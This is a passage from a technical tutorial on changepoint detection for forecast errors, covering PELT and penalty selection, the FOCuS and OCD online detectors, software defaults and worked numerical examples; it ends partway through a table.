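At the fourth error, candidates 0, 1 and 2 would all put the 5 in the same segment as at least one low error. Their totals before the penalty are 13.42, 14 and 13, far above $F(4)=4.25$, so PELT discards all three. In the end, PELT finds one change, after observation 3. The total is 4.92, with 0.67 for each segment and 3.58 for the changepoint, while a single segment would total 29.5. PELT calculated 15 segment costs, and optimal partitioning would have needed 21.

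The change lowers the cost by 28.2, which is much less than the GLR statistic of 65.3 for the same errors. The GLR calculation assumed a baseline mean of exactly zero, while PELT has no baseline yet and has to estimate both levels from three errors each.

### Running time

In a stretch without changes, PELT discards almost no candidates. The best segmentation up to $t$ is a single segment, and splitting it at $s$ lowers the cost before the penalty is added, so PELT keeps $s$. Once a change has occurred and the evidence for it exceeds the penalty, PELT discards the candidates before it, as in the example. The amount of computation at each step therefore depends mostly on the time since the last change.

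Killick and colleagues prove that PELT's expected running time is proportional to $n$, assuming that the number of changes grows in proportion to the length of the record, very long segments are rare, and the average gain in log-likelihood per segment exceeds the penalty. In the worst case PELT never prunes, and the time grows with $n^2$.

A good forecasting model may go years without a change, so forecast errors are often close to PELT's worst case. This hardly matters for daily data, since five years of errors need at most 1.7 million quick calculations, but it matters more for readings taken every second. Maidstone and colleagues developed FPOP, which tracks the cost as a function of the segment's mean and always prunes more than PELT. *DUST* (2025) presents a pruning test that is about as simple as PELT's and stays efficient when changes are few.

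### Speed and accuracy in experiments

Killick and colleagues tested PELT on simulated series of 100 to 50,000 observations, with one change in variance per 100 observations on average, and ran 1,000 repetitions at each length. PELT's running time grew linearly with the series length $n$, even though their penalty also increased with $n$, a case the theorem does not cover. When the number of changes grew more slowly than $n$ or stayed at two, the running time was no longer linear but was still much shorter than for optimal partitioning.

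They also compared it with binary segmentation, a popular approximate method that finds the best single change, splits the record there and repeats the search in each part. It cannot revise a wrong early split. Binary segmentation took about as long as PELT when changes were frequent and could be orders of magnitude faster when they were rare. At 50,000 observations, the cost of PELT's segmentation was more than 1,000 lower. PELT's exact search guarantees a cost at least as low, so the better test was how many true changes each method found to within 10 observations. PELT found more of them for the same share of false ones, and its lead widened as the series grew. But with only two changes, the two methods estimated the variances about equally well. PELT's advantage may therefore be small for a short error record with one or two changes.

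Killick and colleagues applied PELT to hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic from 2005 to 2012 to separate stormy periods from calm ones. PELT found 17 changes in the variance of the hour-to-hour differences. Binary segmentation found six, none of them between 2008 and 2012, despite the stormy winters in those years. The researchers had no independent dates for the seasons, so they judged the result by eye.

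Another simulation tested PELT on changes in autocorrelation. In 91% of the series, PELT reached a lower value of the chosen criterion than Auto-PARM, a program that searches with a genetic algorithm. When changes in the mean were frequent, PELT was between 300 and 40,000 times faster than an exact algorithm by Guillem Rigaill. With two changes in the longest series, Rigaill's algorithm was twice as fast as PELT.

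### Choosing the penalty

Most standard penalties depend on $p$, the number of parameters that each changepoint adds. A change in mean adds two, the new mean and the date of the change. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) sets $\beta=2p$, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC, also called SIC) sets $\beta=p\log n$. For five years of daily errors, the AIC penalty for a change in mean is 4 and the BIC penalty is 15.0.

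The penalty limits how small a change PELT can find. Adding a changepoint at a shift of $d$ standard deviations, with $m$ errors on each side, lowers the cost by about $md^2/2$. With a penalty of 15, a shift of one standard deviation needs about 30 errors on each side, and a shift of half that size needs about 120.

The modified BIC, which Nancy Zhang and David Siegmund proposed in 2007, also depends on where the changes are. For a change in mean, its penalty is $3\log n$ per changepoint plus the logarithm of each segment's share of the record. These logarithms are negative, and more so for shorter segments, so the penalty is largest when the changes are evenly spaced. In the five-year record, the penalty is about 21 for one change in the middle and about 17 for one with only ten errors after it.

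Another approach is to try a range of penalties. Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead (2014) introduced the CROPS algorithm for this in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems*. For a fixed number of changes $k$ and a penalty of $\beta$ per change, the lowest total is $Q_k+\beta k$, where $Q_k$ is the lowest cost without penalties. CROPS runs PELT at both ends of the range and calculates the penalty at which the two segmentations have equal totals. It runs PELT again there, and repeats this on each side until it has found every segmentation that is optimal for some penalty in the range. In their example, a penalty of 5.5 gave 16 changes and a penalty of 11 gave 7. The totals were equal at a penalty of about 7, where PELT found a segmentation with 10 changes.

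The number of PELT runs is at most two more than the difference between the largest and smallest number of changes. *Rapid and Accurate Changepoint Detection of Power System Forced Oscillations* (2025) describes even this many runs as computationally intensive, but they take little compute for a daily error record.

In the six-error example, every penalty between 0.33 and 28.2 gives the same single change, so the exact choice hardly matters. In longer records, the analyst can plot $Q_k$ against $k$ and look for an elbow, the point after which further changes lower the cost only slightly. The elbow is often ambiguous, and the choice then depends partly on judgement.

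Haynes and colleagues also showed that the standard penalties can find far too many changes when the mean drifts. In measurements from an oil well, the mean drifted slowly between abrupt jumps. BIC produced 218 segments, while the segmentation that looked most sensible, from near the elbow, had 12. In simulations with a drifting mean, AIC and BIC both reported many false changes. An adaptive forecasting model that lags behind a moving trend can leave a similar drift in its errors.

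A forecaster sometimes knows when a change was likely, for example because a delivery office took over a neighbouring area on a certain date. *Pi-Change* (2026) is a version of PELT that lowers the penalty for changepoints at dates that prior information supports, and its pruning remains exact.

### Penalties as model selection

Grantham and colleagues treat the choice of changepoints as a choice of regression model. They write the mean at time $t$ as a starting level plus all the jumps up to $t$. Most jumps are zero, and the changepoints are the times of the nonzero jumps. The penalty increases with each nonzero jump, just as the BIC penalty increases with each extra variable in a regression. They prove that if the penalised method returns $k$ changes, no other segmentation with $k$ or fewer fits better. However, the best segmentation with a given number of changes may not be optimal at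 any penalty. In the CROPS example above, no penalty gives 9 or 11 changes.

On this view, changepoints compete with other explanations of the same pattern. Errors that stay positive for three weeks could reflect a shift in the mean or strong autocorrelation, and fitting a model with both means dividing the pattern between them. Grantham and colleagues cite the global temperature record, where some analyses find a surge in the warming rate after the 1970s. Once the analysis allows for an autocorrelation of about 0.53, the surge is no longer statistically significant. It would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

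Regression also explains why changepoints are hard to date exactly. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2024) shows that the variables for neighbouring dates are almost perfectly correlated, so it is hard to tell a change on Tuesday from one on Wednesday. More data on either side does not remove this uncertainty, which is roughly proportional to $1/d^2$, so it is about four times as large for a shift half the size. A forecaster who takes the baseline from the last segment should therefore leave out some errors just after the changepoint. In a backtest, an alarm a day or two before PELT's date is not necessarily false.

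### Spurious segments

The mean cost divides by the variance, so a wrong variance has the same effect as a wrong penalty. Maidstone and colleagues remark that $\sigma$ does not affect the best segmentation, but this is true only when the number of changes is fixed. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, every cost is four times too large, and a penalty of 15 has the effect of one below 4. PELT then splits ordinary noise into segments. It does the same locally if the errors become more variable for a few weeks, as they may at Christmas. In that case, the cost for changes in both mean and variance is a better choice.

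The ordinary sample variance is a poor estimate here because the changes inflate it. In the six-error example it is 5.9. A better estimate uses the differences between successive errors, since each shift in the mean affects only one difference. The median absolute difference in the example is 1. Assuming normal errors, multiplying this by 1.48 and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives a standard deviation of 1.05. Positive autocorrelation makes this estimate too small.

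Outliers can create short false segments. In a year of daily errors the BIC penalty is 11.8 per changepoint, and isolating one day in the middle takes two changepoints, for a total penalty of 23.6. One error of 4.9 standard deviations is enough to outweigh it. Isolating the last day takes only one changepoint, so an error of 3.4 standard deviations is enough there, and a change in the final few days is weak evidence until more errors arrive. A minimum segment length of seven days spreads an outlier's effect over a week, which raises the threshold for a single error in the middle of the record to about 12.9 standard deviations, but PELT can then no longer mark a genuine two-day disruption as a separate segment.

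Autocorrelation causes longer false segments. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically, the variance of a long sum is three times what it would be for independent errors, so a penalty of 15 works like one of about 5. The usual remedy divides the costs by the long-run variance. A seasonal pattern left in the errors can also cause false segments, because PELT may treat each peak as a new level.

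### PELT without a normal distribution

Haynes, Fearnhead and Eckley (2016) removed the assumption of normal errors in *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection*. Their cost compares whole distributions by counting how many errors fall below each of several levels. Let $\hat F(q_j)$ be the share of a segment's errors below level $q_j$, counting ties as half. With $J$ levels, the cost of a segment of $m$ errors is

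$$C=\frac{2\log(2n-1)}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}m\left[-\hat F(q_j)\log\hat F(q_j)-(1-\hat F(q_j))\log(1-\hat F(q_j))\right].$$

The term in brackets is zero when all the errors lie on the same side of a level and largest when half lie on each side. As printed, their formula has the opposite sign, which would favour segments that mix different distributions. The levels are quantiles of the whole record, with more of them in the tails. Haynes and colleagues recommend $4\log n$ levels, rounded up, which gives 31 for five years of daily errors. Splitting a segment never raises this cost, so the pruning proof still holds.

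In a test on 1,000 simulated observations with eleven level shifts and normal noise, nonparametric PELT found 92% of the changes in 1.5 seconds. An earlier exact method with a similar cost function found 93% but took nearly 20 minutes. With heavy-tailed noise, the two methods found 79% and 81%. When only the shape of the distribution changed, with the mean and variance constant, nonparametric PELT found 45%.

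Outliers have less influence on this cost because it depends only on whether each error is above or below each level, so an error of 50 counts the same as one of 10. The cost still treats errors as independent, so autocorrelation remains a problem. Haynes and colleagues applied this cost to a runner's heart rate, where neighbouring readings are far from independent, and used the elbow of a CROPS plot to choose the ten changes they reported.

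### Software and default settings

The main R implementation is the *changepoint* package. According to its manual, *Methods for Changepoint Detection* (Killick, 2024), the function for changes in mean, *cpt.mean*, uses PELT, the modified BIC and a minimum segment length of one by default. PELT became the default method only in version 2.3. The default in an older manual page, R Documentation's *Identifying Changes in Mean*, finds at most one change, so an old script that doesn't set the method can give a different answer after an update. The package offers CROPS as a penalty option and reports each changepoint as the last observation of its segment. *fastcpd* (2024) describes another R package that uses the same recursion and pruning rule as PELT.

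Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018) released the Python package *ruptures* with their *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*. Its PELT class uses squared error as the default cost and a default minimum segment length of two, but the user has to supply the penalty. By default, it also considers only every fifth observation as a possible changepoint, which saves time but means the result is no longer exact. With this setting it could not find the change after observation 3 in the six-error example. Users who want exact dates can set the *jump* parameter to 1.

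The mean cost in *changepoint* and the default cost in *ruptures* do not divide by the variance, so the forecaster must standardise the errors first. For daily forecast errors, a minimum segment length of at least a week and a CROPS search around the BIC penalty are safer than either package's defaults. PELT can be rerun as data arrive, but FOCuS and OCD were designed for that task.

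## Monitoring one error stream with FOCuS

Once the last PELT segment has supplied a baseline, the forecaster can start monitoring with the GLR statistic $G_n$. If $G_n$ is calculated directly, each new error takes one more check than the last. This is manageable for one office's daily errors, but not for the simulations that forecasters use to set thresholds, where 500 series of 100,000 errors would take about 2.5 trillion checks. FOCuS (Functional Online CuSum) calculates the same statistic with about ten checks per error.

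### Fixed sizes and fixed windows

Older methods keep the computation per error constant by fixing something in advance. Page's recursion assumes a shift size and loses power if that size is wrong. A moving window fixes the number of errors to examine, $w$. Its statistic is the square of the sum of the last $w$ errors, divided by $w$. After a shift of $d$ standard deviations, the statistic is about $m^2d^2/w$ when the window contains $m$ shifted errors, and it stops growing at about $wd^2$ when all $w$ errors are shifted. The table gives approximate detection delays at a threshold of 31.

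| Method | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 50 errors | usually missed | 39 |
| Window of 200 errors | 157 | 79 |
| GLR statistic (every window length) | 124 | 31 |

A detector with one window can use a slightly lower threshold for the same false alarm rate, so the table overstates the loss a little. Romano and colleagues show the same weakness on simulated data. A window of 50 quickly found a shift of one standard deviation but missed a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. A third method, which always sums the errors from the first one onward, was slow to detect the change when 8,000 more observations came before it, because those observations diluted the evidence.

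Yu and colleagues proposed a shortcut that checks only windows of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which takes 19 checks at the millionth observation. The best window length usually falls between two of these, and if noise is ignored, the mismatch can lengthen the delay by up to about 41%. Yu and colleagues did not expect anyone to find a theoretically justified method whose total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the record. FOCuS, published a year later, comes close to that rate of growth without approximating the statistic.

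### Solving Page's recursion for every shift size

Page's recursion updates one number, $Q_n$, for one assumed shift $d$. FOCuS treats $d$ as a variable and updates the whole function $Q_n(d)$. It handles positive and negative values of $d$ separately, using the same method, so this description covers only upward shifts.

Let $S_n$ be the sum of the first $n$ standardised errors. If the shift started after observation $s$, the evidence for a shift of size $d$ is

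$$q_s(d)=2d(S_n-S_s)-(n-s)d^2.$$

As a function of $d$, this is a parabola that is zero at $d=0$, peaks when $d$ equals the average error since $s$, and returns to zero at twice that average. Its peak height, $(S_n-S_s)^2/(n-s)$, is the value for start time $s$ in the GLR calculation. $Q_n(d)$ is the maximum of all these parabolas at each $d$, and its highest value is $G_n$.

Most of the parabolas lie below the upper edge for every $d$, so FOCuS can ignore them. Each of the others is highest on one interval of $d$. Parabolas with recent start times are highest for large shifts, and those with older start times are highest for small shifts. FOCuS stores three numbers for each of these parabolas: the start time $s$, the cumulative sum $S_s$, and the left end $l$ of its interval. These numbers do not change when a new error arrives. Only $n$ and $S_n$ change, and all the parabolas share them.

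The update for a new error $e_n$ has five steps.

1. Add $e_n$ to the running sum to get $S_n$.
2. Create an entry for a shift that starts after observation $n$. No errors follow it yet, so its curve is the zero line.
3. Take the most recent of the older entries and calculate $2(S_n-S_s)-(n-s)l$. If the result is zero or negative, delete the entry and repeat this step with the next older one.
4. Stop at the first entry that gives a positive result. The new entry's left end is $2(S_n-S_s)/(n-s)$, where that entry's parabola returns to zero. If no entry is left, the left end is 0.
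5. Calculate the peak of each remaining parabola and compare the largest with the threshold.

The calculation in step 3 has the same sign as the parabola's height at the left end of its interval. If that height is zero or negative, the parabola is below zero for every larger $d$, so starting now is at least as good throughout the interval. Every later error adds the same amount to both curves, so the deleted start time can never become the best again.

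### The six errors, with a baseline of zero

Each entry is written as (time, cumulative sum, left end). For the errors 0, 1, 0, 5, 4 and 5, the first entry is (0, 0, 0).

| $n$ | Error | $S_n$ | Deleted start times | Entries after the update | Peaks | $G_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | none | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | none | (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | (1, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
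| 4 | 5 | 6 | none | (1, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1), (4, 6, 10) | 12, 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 4 | (1, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1), (5, 10, 9) | 25, 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 15 | none | (1, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1), (5, 10, 9), (6, 15, 10) | 45, 65.3, 25 | 65.3 |

The newest entry never needs a check, because its curve is still the zero line. After the fourth error, only start times 1 and 3 need checking, with peaks of 12 and 25, so FOCuS makes two checks instead of four. Start time 2 would have a peak of 12.5, higher than start time 1, but it is not in the list because start time 3 is better for every possible shift size.

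The 25 at the fourth observation comes from a single error of 5, so one large error can raise an alarm without any lasting change. At a threshold of 31, an error of 5.6 standard deviations is enough. If the errors are normal, one this large would occur about once in 40 million observations, but real forecast errors often have heavier tails. A robust version of FOCuS limits how much one error can contribute.

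### The convex hull and the number of candidates

A plot of the cumulative sum against time shows which start times survive. A string stretched tight underneath the points would trace the lower part of their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In the example, the string touches the points at times 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6. FOCuS keeps each of these points that is followed by a rising section of the string, plus the newest point. It drops time 0 because the string is flat from 0 to 1, and a flat section doesn't indicate an upward shift. Each left end in the table is twice the slope of the section leading to that point. The string rises by 0.5 per observation from 1 to 3, so the left end at time 3 is 1.

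Points above the string are poor candidates for the start of a shift. The point at time 4 lies above it because the error before it, 5, was larger than the error after it, 4. Moving the start one step earlier would include the 5, and moving it one step later would exclude the 4. For any shift size, at least one of these moves leaves the evidence as strong or stronger.

This geometry also limits the computation. Each start time enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so Romano and colleagues show that the deletion loop makes fewer than two comparisons per observation on average. A single update can still take longer if it deletes many entries. If the errors are independent with the same continuous distribution, normal or not, a result by Erik Sparre Andersen on the convex hull of a random walk implies that the expected number of candidates for upward shifts, and so of peaks to check,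 is at most $\log n+1$. This bound is 6.9 after a year of daily errors, 8.5 after five years and 14.8 after a million observations. After an undetected change it becomes $2(\log(n/2)+1)$.

With a known baseline, the list for upward shifts holds only about half of these candidates, and in simulations FOCuS stored about eight after a million observations. It also needs to check only one direction at a time, because a positive error lowers every curve for downward shifts. In tests by Romano and colleagues, FOCuS could process a million observations in under a second on an ordinary computer.

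An older algorithm by Gary Lorden runs Page's recursion for the smallest shift of interest and checks every start time since the recursion last returned to zero. In a comparison, it needed less computation than FOCuS only when the smallest shift was about 0.5 standard deviations or more. The amount of computation also varied much more than for FOCuS, and with a smallest shift of 0.8, the algorithm sometimes had to check more than 100 start times.

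In *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, Ward, Romano and colleagues (2023) found a way to skip most of the remaining checks. For each pair of neighbouring candidate start times, the program stores the evidence for a shift that lasts only from the first to the second. Adding the newest peak to the sum of these values gives an upper limit on $G_n$. After the fourth error in the example, the stored value between start times 1 and 3 is 0.5 and the peak for start time 3 is 25, so $G_4$ cannot exceed 25.5. With a threshold of 31, the program can skip start time 1. In their simulations, the program checked about one curve per observation before a change, compared with 7.4 without the shortcut. The number rose briefly after a change, just before the alarm.

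FOCuS is not strictly an online algorithm, because its memory grows with $\log n$. Romano and colleagues suggest capping the number of candidates and, when the list exceeds the cap, deleting one whose interval contains no value from a preset grid of shift sizes. The resulting statistic is never lower than the one from running Page's recursion on the same grid.

### Comparison with grids and moving windows

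Romano and colleagues tested FOCuS on independent normal observations with a known baseline of zero. They compared it with Page's recursion on grids of 10 and 20 shift sizes, and with a moving-window method with 20 window lengths. They generated 100 series of two million observations without a change and used them to set each method's threshold for an average run length of one million. They then added an upward shift after observation 100,000.

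The grid of 10 shift sizes detected changes slightly faster than FOCuS when the true shift was exactly on the grid. Testing fewer sizes makes false alarms less likely at a given threshold, so the grid can use a lower one. FOCuS was faster for shifts between the grid points, sometimes substantially. With 20 sizes the differences were small. FOCuS gained most when the shift was outside the grid's range. The moving windows were clearly the slowest. A version of FOCuS that checked only ten curves performed almost identically to the full version.

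Most of this follows from the rate at which evidence grows in Page's recursion, which is $d(2\delta-d)$ per observation for an assumed size $d$ and a true shift $\delta$, compared with $\delta^2$ for the GLR statistic. An assumed size that is wrong by 20% loses only 4% of the evidence, and one that is wrong by half loses 25%, so a fairly dense grid loses little when the true shift is within its range. The loss can be severe when the shift is outside that range. For example, if the largest assumed size is 1 and the true shift is 4, evidence grows by 7 per observation instead of 16.

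A forecaster who is confident about the range of plausible shifts could therefore use 20 copies of Page's recursion and lose little. FOCuS's main advantage is that it needs no such range. For daily forecasts, the run length in these simulations would mean a false alarm about once in 2,700 years, so an office would use lower thresholds. The simulations also had no autocorrelation or outliers, and the baseline was exactly right.

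### When the baseline is unknown

The baseline mean is estimated from $M$ training errors, so it is typically wrong by about $1/\sqrt M$ standard deviations. If the detector treats the estimate as exact, this error becomes a permanent bias that adds about $1/M$ to the evidence per observation, so the evidence reaches a threshold of 31 after about $31M$ observations. The July to October training period in the Royal Mail example has 123 days, so a typical bias would take about ten years to raise an alarm by itself, and one twice as large would take about two and a half years. The bias therefore matters little over a single season but more for a detector that runs for years.

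The alternative is to estimate the baseline again at every step from the errors before each possible changepoint. This is the statistic that Yu and colleagues studied, and FOCuS calculates it exactly. For a change after observation $s$, it is

$$\frac{s(n-s)}{n}\left(\bar e_{\text{after}}-\bar e_{\text{before}}\right)^2,$$

where the two averages cover the errors after and before the change. Romano and colleagues print an equivalent formula with the sign reversed, so a program that maximised it as printed would pick the wrong candidate. The update loop hardly changes. Left ends can now be negative, because an upward shift could start from any level, so FOCuS keeps every point that the string touches. The limit of $\log n+1$ candidates per direction still holds.

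After the fourth, fifth and sixth of the six errors, this version gives 16.3, 20.8 and 28.2. PELT's changepoint lowered the cost by the same 28.2. This version has not raised an alarm by the sixth error, whereas the version with a baseline of zero raised one at the fifth.

A short history also limits how much evidence can build up. As $n$ grows, $s(n-s)/n$ approaches $s$, so a shift of $d$ standard deviations contributes at most $sd^2$ on average. The next table gives the approximate delay at a threshold of 31.

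| Errors before the shift | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | not detected | 82 |
| 100 | not detected | 45 |
| 365 | 188 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 142 | 32 |
| Known baseline | 124 | 31 |

Yu and colleagues prove a stricter version of this limit for a threshold that rises over time. If the change comes too early for its size, the method will probably never raise an alarm, however long monitoring continues. They also show that the chance of detection is highest soon after the change and then declines, because the threshold keeps rising while the evidence levels off. A detector that restarts after every alarm has this problem after each restart. Running it on the clean training errors before monitoring begins gives it a longer history.

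Romano and colleagues compared the version of FOCuS that treats the baseline as unknown with detectors that estimated the baseline once, from 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training observations. The average run length was again one million, and the change came after 100,000 observations. The unknown-baseline version needed a lower threshold and detected changes much faster when the training period was short, because it kept improving its estimate before the change. With 100,000 training observations, the fixed baseline was better for very small shifts and the unknown baseline was slightly better for larger ones.

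### Squared errors, counts and interval misses

The rule for deleting start times depends only on averages. A start time stays in the list if the values just before it average less than the values just after it. Ward and colleagues prove that the same rule works for other common distributions, including the Poisson for counts, the binomial for yes/no data and the gamma for positive values. Only the height of each peak changes, and the table gives it on the doubled scale for a stretch of $m$ values with average $v$ and a known baseline.

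| Data | Baseline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised errors, shift in mean | mean 0 | $mv^2$ |
| Squared standardised errors, change in variance | average 1 | $m(v-1-\log v)$ |
| Positive values, gamma with shape $k$ | average $\mu_0$ | $2km\left(\frac v{\mu_0}-1-\log\frac v{\mu_0}\right)$ |
| Interval misses, recorded as 1 or 0 | probability $p_0$ | $2m\left[v\log\frac v{p_0}+(1-v)\log\frac{1-v}{1-p_0}\right]$ |

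The formula for a change in variance is the gamma formula with $k=1/2$ and $\mu_0=1$, because the square of a standard normal error has a gamma distribution with shape 1/2. The mean of seven independent squared errors has a gamma distribution with shape 3.5, so a forecaster who stores only a weekly mean squared error can use the gamma formula too. For 95% intervals, five misses in a row give a statistic of 30.0, just under a threshold of 31, and six give 35.9.

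A simpler way to look for a change in variance is to run the ordinary detector for shifts in the mean on the squared errors. Ward and colleagues compared this with the variance model, running 100 simulations for each size of change with thresholds set for an average run length of 100,000. After 1,000 observations, the parameter for the spread of the errors changed from 1 to 0.75, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 or 2. They call this parameter a variance, but it is a standard deviation in their formulas. The variance model detected the change to 2 only slightly faster, but its advantage grew as the changes became smaller.

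Squared normal errors have a long right tail, so large errors that occur by chance can trigger the mean detector. An error of 4 standard deviations has a square of 16. The mean detector, applied to the standardised squares, gives this one value a score of 112.5, while the variance formula gives it 12.2. The mean detector therefore needs a much higher threshold to avoid false alarms, which delays detection most when the change is small.

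### Changes in mean and variance together

The mean and variance of forecast errors often change at the same time, as they did at the start of the Royal Mail peak. A joint detector tracks both the sum of the errors and the sum of their squares. The candidate changepoints are then corners of a convex hull whose three dimensions are the two sums and time. Their expected number grows with $(\log n)^2$ instead of $\log n$, which is still manageable.

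Romano, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *focus and focus-cpt*, show how to build this detector with their R and Python packages, released with a shared C++ core. For each stretch of $m$ errors, the cost is

$$m\log\hat\sigma^2+\frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2}\sum(e_t-\bar e)^2,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance. Like PELT's cost for this kind of change, it fails when all the errors in a stretch are identical. The remedy is a floor on the variance, which their example sets at 1. Their printed formula takes the minimum of the estimate and 1, which would put a ceiling on the variance and leave the problem in place. The code does the right thing and takes the maximum.

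The paper's example uses the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning or losing margin in each basketball game. With a threshold of 32.8, set by resampling earlier games, the detector found a change in the 2014–15 season, when LeBron James returned to the team. A floor of 1 on the estimated variance suits basketball margins, which vary by many points. It does not suit standardised forecast errors, whose variance is 1 before any change, because it would hide almost any fall in variance. A very low floor can cause false alarms. With a floor of 0.01, two nearly equal errors in a row add about 9.2 to the evidence by chance. The floor should be somewhat below the smallest variance that the forecaster expects to see.

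### Using the focus package

The package splits the algorithm between two functions. *detector_update* adds an error and updates the candidates, and *get_statistics* calculates the evidence for a chosen type of data. The baseline is treated as unknown unless the user supplies one through the argument *theta0*. The October 2026 manual, *Online Changepoint Detection in Univariate and Multivariate Data Streams* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026), lists normal, Poisson, yes/no and gamma data, and versions for autocorrelated, nonparametric and multivariate data. The package paper also lists a normal model for changes in variance, but the manual does not. Users can instead feed in squared errors and choose the gamma family with a shape of 0.5.

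The first example in the package paper has 100 normal observations with mean 0, then a shift to mean 1. With a threshold of 20 and an unknown baseline, the alarm came at observation 141, 41 observations after the shift. The delay formula gives about 25. Chance explains much of the difference, since the 41 shifted observations averaged only 0.86. At the alarm, the detector held 12 candidates. The same example in Python used different random numbers, and the alarm came after 117 observations. In the example from CRAN's *focus*, the mean fell by 1 after 1,000 observations, and the alarm came 35 observations later at the same threshold. Single runs vary too much to show how fast a detector is, so a forecaster should judge it on many simulated series.

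The package reports statistics for normal data on the doubled scale, but its statistics for Poisson and gamma data are half as large as under the package paper's definition, which includes the factor of two. For example, for the two observations 0.5 and 0.1 and a gamma shape of 2, the package reports 1.18, while the definition gives 2.35. A threshold of 31 on the doubled scale therefore becomes 15.5 for the gamma version. Thresholds simulated with the package itself need no conversion.

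As with the PELT packages, users have to standardise the errors before using the normal version. Lancaster University's *How to Perform Online (or Real-Time) Changepoint Detection in R* applies the normal version to raw counts whose rate rises from 10 to 15. This gives a statistic of 6,426, compared with 262 from the Poisson version. A factor of two comes from the different scales of the two statistics, and the remaining factor of about 12 is roughly the variance of the counts.

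Users can also look for changes in one direction only. In CRAN's example, the mean rises by 1.5 after 800 observations. The detector for increases raised an alarm 16 observations later, and the detector for decreases raised none. Romano and colleagues ran one detector for each direction on recordings of brain activity, with separate thresholds. The same arrangement would suit a delivery office where a shortage of staff costs more than a surplus, because the office could set a lower threshold for volumes above the forecast.

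Another option, *anomaly_intensity*, keeps a start time only while the average error since then is at least a chosen size. CRAN's example sets this size to 2 and includes two disruptions of ten observations each. With a threshold of 20, the disruption of 3 standard deviations raised an alarm at its third observation, and the disruption of 5 standard deviations did so at its first. The alarm for the larger disruption continued for 17 observations after the disruption ended, because the ten large errors kept the average high. This option could help an office spot a snowstorm or a strike, but it would miss a lasting bias of half a standard deviation.

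## Monitoring many error streams with OCD

FOCuS monitors one stream, but most organisations issue many forecasts, for different products, regions or delivery offices. A change can be too small to find in any one stream and still be clear in all of them together. Suppose the mean forecast error at each of 100 offices shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, up at some and down at others. At a threshold of 31, a detector monitoring one office takes about 3,100 days to detect the shift. The squared shifts of the 100 offices add up to 1, so each day's errors together provide as much evidence as a single error shifted by one standard deviation.

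If all the offices shift in the same direction, the forecaster can monitor their total. The sum of 100 independent standardised errors, divided by 10, has a standard deviation of 1, and in this example its mean shifts by 1, so FOCuS would need about 31 days to detect the shift. Shifts in opposite directions cancel in the total, as they would if Royal Mail moved some delivery routes from one office to its neighbour. OCD (online changepoint detection) needs no assumption about which streams change or in which direction.

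### The model

Chen and colleagues assume that $p$ streams each deliver one standardised error at every time step. Before the change, all the errors are independent and normal with mean zero and variance one. After it, the mean of stream $j$ is $\theta_j$ and the variance is still one. All the affected streams change at the same time. The total size of the change is

$$\vartheta=\sqrt{\theta_1^2+\dots+\theta_p^2}.$$

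The total size of a change is 1 if one office shifts by a whole standard deviation, and also if 100 offices each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation. The sparsity is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second. The user has to supply $\beta$, the smallest total size that the detector should look for. The method also treats the baseline of every stream as known, which is a demanding assumption when there are many streams.

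### How OCD works

OCD runs Page's recursion in every stream for a grid of assumed shifts,

$$b=\pm\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{2^{\ell}\log_2(2p)}},\qquad \ell=0,1,\dots,\lfloor\log_2 p\rfloor+1.$$

The grid has to cover a wide range of sizes because a change of total size $\vartheta$ can shift one stream by $\vartheta$ or all $p$ streams by $\vartheta/\sqrt p$ each. The logarithm in the denominator is there for the proofs. With 100 streams and $\beta=1$, the grid has eight sizes from 0.36 down to 0.03, each with both signs.

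Page's recursion also estimates when the change started, which it takes to be the last time the recursion was at zero. The number of observations since then is the tail length, $t$. OCD uses the tail length from one stream, the anchor, to set how far back it sums the errors in all the others. For each anchor and each assumed shift $b$, OCD processes a new set of errors in four steps.

1. Add one to $t$, and add each stream's new error to that stream's running sum.
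2. Calculate $2bA-b^2t$, where $A$ is the anchor's own sum. If the result is zero or negative, set $t$ and all $p$ sums back to zero.
3. Keep the result as the diagonal statistic, which measures the evidence in the anchor alone.
4. For each of the other streams, divide the square of its sum by $t$. Add these numbers to get the off-diagonal statistic.

Step 4 uses the same quantity as the GLR statistic but skips the search over start times. It leaves out the anchor because the recursion selects the tail to make the anchor's sum large. The selection doesn't use the other streams, so each of their terms still averages one when there is no change.

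OCD has two versions of the off-diagonal statistic. The dense version includes all the other streams, while the sparse version includes only those whose sum, divided by $\sqrt t$, is at least $a$ in absolute value, to keep out noise from streams that have not changed. The theory uses $a=\sqrt{8\log(p-1)}$, or 6.1 for 100 streams. Chen and colleagues found this too strict in practice and use $\sqrt{2\log p}$, or 3.0, in their software. OCD takes the maximum of each statistic (diagonal, dense and sparse) over all anchors and assumed shifts, and raises an alarm when any of the three reaches its threshold.

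In the following example, stream A contains the six errors from the earlier sections and is the anchor, with an assumed shift of $b=1$. Stream B has a smaller shift after the third observation and stream C has none.

| $n$ | Errors in A, B, C | Tail length | Sums in A, B, C | Diagonal statistic | Dense statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, −1, 1 | 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
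| 3 | 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
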